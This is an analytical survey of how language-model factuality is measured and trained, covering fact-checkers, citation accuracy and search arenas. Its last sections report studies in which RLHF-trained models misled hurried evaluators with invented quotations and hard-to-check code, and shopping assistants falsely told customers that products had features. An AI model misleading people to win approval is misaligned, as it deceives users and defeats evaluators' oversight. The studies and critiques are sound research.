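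If the other disputed claims were similar, SAFE was right about at most 93% of all the claims and the freelancers at most 77%. These are upper limits because SAFE and the freelancers may sometimes have agreed on a wrong answer. The test was unfair to the freelancers, who could use only Wikipedia. When Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, they found support for three. Some of the freelancers' "errors" were therefore correct answers about whether Wikipedia supported a claim. SAFE's own developers settled the disputes, which is another weakness of the test.

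Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, gave people the same web access as the program. Three people independently checked 786 claims from biographies, and the majority verdict counted as correct. SAFE matched it on 84.5% of claims and FActScore on 70.0%. FActScore often failed because it used only one Wikipedia page. For example, the name of the director of *The Devil's Advocate* is missing from the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty but appears on the page on the film.

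Zhao and colleagues' own program, BAFE, matched the majority on 89.3% of claims. It checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search if it finds no support there. The researchers think that SAFE's extra searches mostly return duplicates and distracting snippets. SAFE took 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer, while BAFE took 7 minutes and cost $0.07.

Experts can also miss errors. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts agreed only moderately about which claims were true (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.39). A fact-checking review then looked at more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. For instance, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. However,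 the review covered only claims the judge had flagged, so it can't show how often experts caught errors that the judge missed.

Results for whole answers are similar. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that AI judges with fact-checking tools picked the more factual of two LongFact answers more reliably than human annotators did. This result and the Google DeepMind study of Gemini's sentences suggest that a program with a search engine often makes fewer mistakes than a person working quickly. They don't show that the program is better than a careful expert, because in several of these studies careful people supplied the labels that counted as correct.

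### Which claims to check

A score also depends on how the program splits the answer into claims. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE turned one remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". It also extracted "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". An answer can gain or lose points on such claims without being any more or less accurate.

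VeriScore, an alternative to SAFE, extracts only claims that someone could plausibly verify, and reads the surrounding sentences to identify what words like "he" refer to. Three raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgements. However, the raters were looking for lists with the least unverifiable content. To save time and money, the researchers had also left out the step in which SAFE drops irrelevant claims, and SAFE might have done somewhat better with it.

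People who compared 320 claims extracted by VeriScore with Google results found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and didn't settle the other 42%. VeriScore counts both of the last two groups as unsupported, so a precision of 55% doesn't mean that the other 45% of claims are false. Many, such as a claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, are just hard to check from search snippets.

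Some claims also matter more than others. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked each claim against pages from approved websites, at about $7.50 per claim, and marked how important it was to the question. Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly. One answer wrongly said that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. If that answer had also contained ten true background claims, its precision would have been 91%, even though it answered the user's question wrongly.

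Niwa and colleagues tested six models as fact-checkers, and all six checked direct answers less accurately than background claims. An automatic checker's average accuracy may therefore overstate how well it checks what users most want to know.

### Accuracy or completeness

Precision favours short answers, because an answer with one true claim and nothing else scores 100%. Wei and colleagues therefore introduced F1@K, which also rewards completeness. If an answer contains T claims, of which S are supported, then

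precision = S/T, recall = min(S/K, 1), and F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

K is the number of supported claims a complete answer should have. An answer with no supported claims scores 0. The table compares two answers with K set to 64.

| | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 18 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Long answer | 60 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

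The short answer is better by precision, and the long one is much better by F1@64. Neither ranking is wrong. A student who wants an overview may prefer 60 true claims even if they come with 20 doubtful ones, while someone who will act on the answer without checking it may prefer the short answer, which has only two doubtful claims. F1@K would also favour the short answer if K were below 22, so the ranking depends partly on the choice of K.

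Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Either way, K depends on how much the other models write, so a model can lose points because its competitors are wordy. Song and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The version that wrote about 9 sentences per answer scored 43.5 and the one that wrote about 16 scored 56.0, a gap they attribute to the difference in length.

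F1@K can also reward guessing. Until an answer has K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is above S/(T + K). For the short answer above, that threshold is 18/84, or 21%. A model that maximised F1@64 would therefore add some claims that were probably false. Answer keys that give no credit for "I don't know" also reward guessing.

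Longer answers tend to be slightly less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, 94.5% of the claims were supported at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500 words. The researchers conclude that the model gives its most reliable facts first and then runs out of them. Early errors didn't explain the decline, since deliberately putting a mistake in the first sentence had almost no effect on the accuracy of the rest.

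### Training on a factuality score

A fact-checker's verdicts can also be used to train a model. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, with VeriScore as the fact-checker. They first tried DPO, using VeriScore's precision to pair a more factual answer with a less factual one from the ten the model wrote for each prompt. The more factual answer is often shorter because it leaves out false statements, so a model trained on such pairs can learn to write less instead of more accurately. To prevent this, they used only pairs in which the answers' lengths differed by at most 10%.

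They then turned to online reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for the answers it writes during training. The reward for an answer in the right format was

S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × R,

where R is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's and 0 otherwise. The first term is close to precision, but the added 1 gives some credit for detail: one true claim on its own earns 0.50, and ten earn 0.91. The second term rewards detail directly. The third is meant to stop the model from padding its answers with true but irrelevant facts. In an early run, the researchers had asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

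The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. VeriScore measured precision and detail, and GPT-4o compared each answer's helpfulness with that of the untrained model's answer.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| DPO with pairs of similar length | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reward for precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
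| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Matching the lengths stopped DPO from making answers less detailed on average, but GPT-4o still found them less helpful. The model with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate, because it added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Rewarding relevance lowered precision somewhat but brought the win rate back above 50%, and Chen and colleagues chose that version as their main model.

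No person checked any of these results. The researchers say that human fact-checking would have been too expensive, citing the FActScore estimate of $4 per answer. They used different models as judges in training and in the final evaluation, so the model is less likely to have merely learned one judge's quirks. But the training reward and the final precision score both come from versions of VeriScore, so a weakness in that method could raise both.

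A later study, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), gives some reason for doubt. Amatya, Setty and colleagues rebuilt five factuality-training methods, including Chen and colleagues', applied them all to the same Llama model and compared them on four tests. Only two results, both on long answers, were significantly better than the untrained model's. The rebuilt version of Chen and colleagues' method raised precision on biographies only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. They used only a tenth of the original amount of training, so this doesn't refute the earlier result.

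The rebuilt model also still padded its answers, with supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence source, the value of K or the model judge altered the scores more than any training method did.

### Correcting the preference data

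Another approach is to correct the preferences themselves. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of a rater who prefers a confident answer that Australia's capital is Sydney to a plain "Canberra". Ordinary DPO would train the model to give the false answer. Their method, F-DPO, labels every answer as factual or not and swaps the pair if only the rejected answer is factual. It then trains harder on pairs where one answer is factual and the other isn't. In the loss for those pairs,

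loss = −log σ(β(m − λ)),

σ is the logistic function, β is a scaling constant, and m measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. Subtracting λ means the model needs a larger m to reach the same loss. For all other pairs λ is zero, which gives ordinary DPO.

The researchers trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini labelled the training answers and scored the results from 0 to 10. A factuality score below 5 counted as a hallucination. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each model.

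| | Untrained | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, researchers' own test set | 22.0% | 22.1% | 11.6% |
| Hallucination rate, AlpacaEval prompts | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Helpfulness, researchers' own test set | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Helpfulness, AlpacaEval prompts | 8.2 | 8.1 | 8.2 |

F-DPO nearly halved the hallucination rate on test questions from the same source as the training data, but made little difference on AlpacaEval, where there were few hallucinations to remove. Helpfulness didn't fall on average, though it dropped slightly for Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval.

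The judge also interpreted factuality rather broadly. It gave one answer 1 out of 10 because the answer promoted illegal behaviour, and gave the F-DPO model 9 for declining a similar request. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from more refusals of harmful requests. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of answers, but people didn't evaluate the main results. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions provide better evidence because they have a fixed answer key. On these, Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO.

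People can also supply the factuality labels. For *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) had annotators check about 93,000 sentences from answers to Chinese search queries. One person judged whether each sentence matched the supplied documents, and another used the web and other sources to judge whether it was true. Both checks matter because an accurate document can still mislead. For example, an answer that George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949 seems to match a document that says the book was published that year, but he wrote it in 1948.

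A reward model trained on these labels was poor at finding false sentences, with an F1 score of 0.34. Even so, combining it with a reward for general preference raised the number of entirely correct answers from 48 to 59 on 94 difficult queries, and from 66 to 86 on 100 easier ones. On the difficult queries, the new answers were more useful than the original model's in 43 cases and less useful in 20. GPT-4.1, rather than the people who labelled the training data, judged the correctness and usefulness of these answers.

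### Short questions with known answers

Short-answer tests avoid many of these problems because the correct answer is known in advance. In OpenAI's SimpleQA, a grading model only has to compare a reply with the answer key and mark it correct, incorrect or not attempted. AA-Omniscience, the set of expert questions that the RSI Arena researchers used, is graded in much the same way.

The treatment of refusals can still distort the result. KnowRL, one of the methods Amatya and colleagues tested, raised a model's SimpleQA score from 2.0% to 5.7% on a measure that excludes unanswered questions, but the trained model declined most of the questions. A model that gets 20 of 1,000 questions right scores 2.0%. If it declines 650 of the questions it would have got wrong, its score rises to 5.7% with no more correct answers. Declining may well be the right thing to do, but a higher score obtained this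 way doesn't show that the model knows more.

Little direct evidence shows whether short-answer scores match people's judgements of factuality in longer answers, and none of the training studies above tested this. The freelancers who checked the FActScore biographies found more errors towards the end, a pattern that one-line answers are too short to show. Factuality scores can also differ between kinds of long answer. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4o had the highest VeriScore of 16 models on biographies and history questions, but scored lower than a version of Mistral with only 7 billion parameters on ordinary requests that users had shared from ChatGPT.

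## Cited answers from search assistants, rated for fluency, usefulness and support

Search assistants, such as Perplexity or ChatGPT with web search, cite web pages in their answers, so a reader can check a claim by opening the page. People can therefore rate whether the cited pages support an answer, as well as how fluent and useful it seems.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, collected all three ratings for the same answers. They put 1,450 questions to four assistants in early 2023 and had 34 Mechanical Turk workers rate the answers. The workers first saw each answer without its citations and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was fluent and, separately, that it was helpful and informative. They then saw the citations and judged whether each page supported the sentence that cited it.

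### Citation recall and citation precision

The researchers summarised the judgements of support with two measures:

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations / all sentences that make a claim about the world

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations.

Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. The second says that cycling is the safest form of exercise, but cites the cholesterol page, which doesn't mention safety. The third says that most doctors recommend cycling, and has no citation. Only the first sentence is fully supported, so recall is 1/3. Two of the three citations help support their sentence, so precision is 2/3. If the first sentence had cited only the heart page, that citation would not have counted as support, because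 partial support counts only when a sentence's citations together support all of it.

Neither measure is the same as factuality. A false sentence gets full marks if the cited page contains the same error, and a true sentence lowers recall if it has no citation.

| Assistant | Fluency | Usefulness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
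| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 4.48 | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% |

Raters found the answers fluent and useful even though the citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. The assistant with the most accurate citations had the lowest ratings. Across the four assistants, citation precision correlated at −0.96 with usefulness and −0.84 with fluency (the latter calculated from the table). Citation recall had weaker negative correlations with both, but only because of YouChat. Among the other three assistants, higher recall went with higher ratings.

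Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains the result for precision. Bing Chat's sentences were closest to the wording of the pages they cited. A copied sentence is nearly always supported, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution.

Four assistants, like the four Llama 2 models, are too few to establish a general rule. A correlation as strong as −0.96 would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and this was the strongest of the four correlations between the ratings and the citation measures. Because it compares the assistants' averages, it can't establish Liu and colleagues' claim that the responses that seem more helpful are often those with inaccurate citations. Within each assistant, the better-supported answers might also have been the more useful ones.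 Workers also rated usefulness before they saw any citations, so the study didn't test whether people overlook bad ones.

### Whether voters reward citations that don't support the claim

Search Arena, a section of Chatbot Arena that opened in March 2025, compares assistants that can search the web, and its voters see the citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed the section's first seven weeks, with 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. Only about a fifth of the requests were for a simple fact. The rest were for things like recommendations, analysis or a summary of several sources.

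The researchers added the number of citations to the Bradley–Terry model, much as style control adds length. Answers with one standard deviation more citations had about 23% higher odds of winning. To see whether the quality of the citations mattered, the researchers took about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request, 780 in all, and downloaded the cited pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into pairs of one claim and one cited page, and labelled each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the labels, but the paper gives no agreement rate.

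Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant citations had one of 0.27, which correspond to about 33% and 31% higher odds per standard deviation. The number of contradicted claims had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, and may be swayed by the mere presence of citations.

That may be right, but length could produce much of the same pattern. A longer answer contains more claims and so more citations of every kind, and length had a larger coefficient (0.33) than the number of citations. The analysis of support doesn't appear to adjust for length. The "irrelevant" label is also broad. When the researchers read some of these cases, they found tangential sources and invented connections, but also inferences that went only slightly beyond the cited page. A voter could reasonably value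 an answer containing some of those slight inferences. Miroyan and colleagues describe their results as correlational, and a stronger test would add irrelevant citations to randomly chosen answers.

The votes still seem to carry some information about facts. The researchers entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary chat arena with and without web search, and hid the search version's citations. Voters had no clear preference overall but preferred the search version for factual questions. They may have been responding to accuracy, or just to the more precise names and numbers from searching.

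Scores on SimpleQA, a factuality benchmark with a fixed answer key, predicted the votes poorly. Ten of the assistants scored between 89% and 93% on 500 SimpleQA questions, and their scores correlated with their Search Arena win rates at 0.58, too low to rule out chance with ten models. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered about 91% of the questions correctly, yet GPT-4o mini won 29% of its comparisons and Gemini won 67%. With web search, these assistants find short facts about equally well, so voters must have preferred Gemini's answers for some other reason.

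### An automatic test that matches the votes

*DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic alternative to the voters. It is designed for research assistants, which run many searches and combine the results in a report. An examiner, Gemini 3 Pro, collects linked web pages on a topic, then writes a question that requires several of them and a checklist of the facts a correct answer should contain. Two assistants answer, and the examiner compares their answers with the checklist and then considers presentation. It usually makes the next question harder, and continues until one assistant is clearly ahead or the match reaches its limit.

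| Assistant | Search Arena rating | DR-Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Search | 1,201 | 1,084 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Grounding | 1,142 | 1,054 |
| o3 Search | 1,139 | 1,041 |
| Grok 4 Search | 1,138 | 958 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 Search | 1,130 | 921 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro High | 1,125 | 942 |

DR-Arena's ranking and the voters' ranking differ only in the order of the last two assistants, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders would match the votes that closely, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But apart from GPT-5.1, voters showed little preference among the assistants. The second-placed one should beat the sixth in only 52% of votes, so the human ranking is uncertain.

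The two also differ in the size of the gaps between models. Gemini leads Grok by 96 points on DR-Arena but by only 4 on Search Arena. The Pearson correlation is therefore lower, at 0.74, below the 0.81 needed for significance with six models.

Some of the agreement was built into the examiner's instructions, which tell it to simulate human preference, to reward bold headings, bullet points and tables, and generally to prefer answers with more citations. Earlier studies of Arena and Search Arena votes had linked similar features to winning. When Gao, Zhao and colleagues removed the checklist, the Spearman correlation fell to 0.83 and the Pearson correlation only to 0.72. Most of the agreement with voters therefore doesn't depend on checking answers against the checklist.

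### Wage figures from the wrong year

Voters ranked Claude just above Perplexity, but DR-Arena ranked Perplexity higher. Gao, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the examiner penalised "hallucinated numbers" that voters may have overlooked because Claude wrote so well. Their example is a question about which occupations had a higher median wage than software developers in official US figures for 2024. Perplexity put the developers' wage at $131,450 and that of computer and information systems managers at $171,200, both matching the checklist. Claude gave $130,160 and $169,510 in more polished prose. The examiner judged Perplexity's answer much better.

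Claude's figures were about 1% too low, but they probably weren't invented. The examiner called them outdated, and according to the paper's appendix, the managers' wage was likely the 2023 figure. The examiner was right to mark them down because they were wrong for 2024. But an old official figure is a different kind of mistake from an invented one, because a reader could have found it in last year's table.

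The examiner wrote the question, and no Search Arena visitor voted on these two answers, so there is no direct evidence of how voters would have reacted. The paper says only that a human evaluator might have preferred Claude's. The reversal needs no special explanation, because Claude's 5-point lead on Search Arena means it should win only 50.7% of votes against Perplexity. It would take more than 18,000 direct votes to establish a lead that small.

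The suggestion is still plausible, since confident wording made people miss errors in other experiments. But if voters miss wrong numbers, matching their votes is poor evidence that a test catches them. As with the model judges in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, an examiner that missed the same errors as voters would match their votes better than one that caught them. Gao, Zhao and colleagues present the correlation of 0.94 as evidence that DR-Arena is reliable, and the disagreement over Claude as a sign that it is stricter than people. Both could be true if the assistants that voters like also tend to be accurate. The correlation shows that DR-Arena predicts votes fairly well, but it can't establish that those assistants are accurate. Finding out whether DR-Arena detects errors requires a comparison with the sources.

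The researchers made a small comparison of this kind. Two computer science students audited 30 matches and found 89% of the checklists factually correct. Their agreement with the examiner's verdicts, measured by kappa, was 0.91, slightly higher than their agreement with each other (0.88). However, they worked from material that included the examiner's own logs, which may have influenced them. The paper also describes a match in which the examiner, relying on memory, overruled a correct checklist and gave the win to the assistant with the wrong answer.

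### Checking citations by hand in 2026

The most informative recent comparison of automatic and human judgments is *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI. Five hired experts assessed reports on computer science questions and, in one task, checked citations against excerpts from the sources. On the same claims, the experts and a model judge agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported and 75% on whether a citation was relevant support. The judge was usually more lenient, so automatic citation scores of this kind may be somewhat too high.

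The experts also ranked whole reports by overall preference. The judge's citation scores matched an expert's preference in only about 42% of pairs, counting ties as a possible result. The experts agreed with one another in just 55% of pairs, so the judge's figure could hardly have been much higher. Hwang and colleagues conclude that preference rankings are suitable for testing how well a benchmark ranks systems, but not for testing its ratings of individual reports or qualities.

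Unlike in the 2023 study, experts tended to prefer reports with better citation support. Kendall's tau between citation scores and preferences on individual reports was 0.15 to 0.20 when experts only ranked the reports, and 0.22 to 0.38 when they first checked citations and other qualities. Checking may have made them care more about support, but the questions used in that second condition were also closer to their expertise.

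Studies ask human checkers to judge quite different things. Annotators for *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) use only the cited passage and ignore whether the claim might be true. Those for *DeepFact* (2026) label a sentence contradictory if a reliable source contradicts any claim in it and no equally strong source supports that claim. The first task measures support, while the second is much closer to measuring factuality.

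Many unsupported sentences have faulty citations rather than invented claims. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through research systems in which several models pass notes to one another. In NVIDIA's AI-Q, 85% of the errors in final reports arose with the model that coordinates the work and assembles the report. About 31% of those were claims that its notes didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as a missing citation for something that was in the notes. To test their automatic method, the researchers had graduate students classify 50 sentences by hand. The method chose the same one of six labels as the students 76% of the time. Both compared sentences with the notes, so neither would catch an error already in the notes.

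Larger automatic surveys suggest that citations often link to relevant pages that don't support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models. For the 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who only glanced at a linked page would usually not notice a problem.

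These percentages depend heavily on the method. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may not have been meant to cover all of them. They also used a model as the judge, and calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

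They found that support fell as models searched more. When they raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and the pages were relevant. Search Arena's voters, by contrast, preferred the version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that drew on more search results. It won 64% of its comparisons, while the standard version won 58%. The models and questions differ, so the two results don't prove that voters' preferences conflict with support, but a developer who added sources to win votes would have good reason to check whether those sources still supported the text.

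## Whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing

When raters miss false claims, training a model on their ratings rewards those claims along with true ones. Approval can then rise because more of the model's answers are right, or because its wrong answers are harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and concluded that RLHF had mainly made wrong answers more convincing. Three other researchers have since found serious faults in the experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

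### Correctness, approval and the training reward

The experiment measures correctness, human approval and the training reward separately. Careful judges with no time limit, or a full set of tests, determine correctness. Human approval is one person's judgment, made within a few minutes. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that approval. If it has the same weaknesses as human judgment, training can raise approval without raising correctness.

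For reading comprehension, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. For programming, they used APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem and counts a program as correct if it passes all of them.

The researchers first trained two models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, to imitate good answers, then applied RLHF with PPO. For reading comprehension, they tried a task-specific reward model trained to imitate people's verdicts on such arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward had a correlation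 of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts and higher than the 0.49 between true correctness and people's verdicts.

The reading comprehension evaluators were 35 people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programming evaluators were ten computer science or electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct verdicts. Both groups judged whether answers were correct, so "approval" here is narrower than a general preference.

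| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the two rates cover the same questions.

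Correctness barely changed. If we assume it did not change at all, the first two rows imply that nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. Accepting another wrong answer raises both approval and the error rate, while rejecting another right answer lowers approval and raises the error rate. With the task-specific reward, accepted wrong answers must therefore have risen by (6.0 + 15.6)/2, or about 11 points, as a share of all answers, while accepted right answers fell by about 5 points. The changes in accepted wrong and right answers were +8 and +1 points with the general reward, and +14 and 0 in programming.

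An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. The time limit probably contributed, since most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens. But the limit was the same before and after RLHF, so it can't explain the increase by itself. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible ones can't explain the increase either. The programming result is the least certain, because it is based on ten people and is only just statistically significant.

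The evaluators' comments suggest that before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, while afterwards they were more consistent and used invented quotations and statistics that looked authoritative. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, a program written after RLHF passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

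As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Correctness rose on both tasks, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the imitation rewards. This suggests the choice of reward caused most of the effect.

### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a detailed criticism of the experiment, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had meant to build on the experiment, and re-ran its original code for reading comprehension with the general reward. At first they reproduced the pattern, with the reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

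Chandna and colleagues traced this to the code, which cut every story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o, which they asked to check the shortened stories, judged that about 86 to 88% no longer contained enough to answer the questions. The model usually had to guess, so it could improve its reward only by arguing better.

The reward model's input included the question, the two options, and the language model's answer and argument, but not the story, so it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. Chandna and colleagues consider both problems major bugs and note that the original paper discusses neither.

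They then gave both models the full stories. This required replacing Llama 2, which can read at most 4,096 tokens, with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose along with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50% as the reward rose.

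To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues restored the shortened stories and the reward model that isn't shown the story, while keeping their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on the full stories. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original decline, although the critique's summary attributes the decline entirely to it. The older model or its prompts must have contributed. Chandna and colleagues also define failure more strictly than the original study, which reported rising approval with flat correctness. A reward that rose while accuracy stayed at chance would still fit that description.

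Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, so nobody knows the false positive rate of the corrected model. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more persuasive when it is wrong. They also re-ran only one of the three settings. In programming, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense, unreadable code. But they did not train a corrected programming model, and they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect in programming. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

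### The original researchers' reply

The original researchers replied that they had deliberately used a flawed reward because they wanted to study poor supervision. They said they had not prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive anyone. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. They added that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have to do so. They still say the deception was unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

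The reply is convincing about intent but less so about realism. A hurried person with the story open can search it for a quotation, as the study's evaluators could. Shortening the story also put the model at a disadvantage, not its supervisor, and a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid that. However, correctness rose in the control experiment. If the control used the same shortened stories, some improvement was possible without most of the text, and training on the imitation rewards didn't produce it.

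The experiment is therefore good evidence that RLHF can teach a model to mislead hurried people when the reward can't distinguish true answers from false ones and the model often lacks the information to answer correctly. It gives little idea of how large the effect would be in a well-built system. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, including Fluri, argue more broadly in *Position* (2026) that many studies of deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) need stronger evidence before anyone bases safety decisions on them.

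### Shopping assistants that knew the facts

In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the model usually had the information it needed. The researchers trained Llama models as shopping assistants that could see a table of each product's price and features, with some entries missing. The customer, played by another model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to ask the assistant about features. It also chose the better of two conversations. In ordinary training, the customer made this choice immediately after deciding what to buy. In hindsight training, the customer first learned whether the product met its requirement.

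The researchers scored each purchase separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. During ordinary training, satisfaction rose steadily while the purchase score fell below zero.

Two hundred people then tried Llama 3 8B assistants trained in one of the two ways.

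| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that relied on them would not have noticed that one assistant was misleading its customers. The human study did not include the assistant from before training, so it can't show that training raised people's approval. Participants also couldn't look up a product elsewhere, as real shoppers often can.

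*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, compared models before and after ordinary training. It measured how often Llama 3 8B told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted.

| What the assistant's table showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

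Over the same training, the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose above 80%. The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it had mainly stopped reporting the facts rather than become confused about them. Models rather than people classified the claims and simulated the customers, but it is fairly easy to classify whether an assistant said that a television has 8K resolution.

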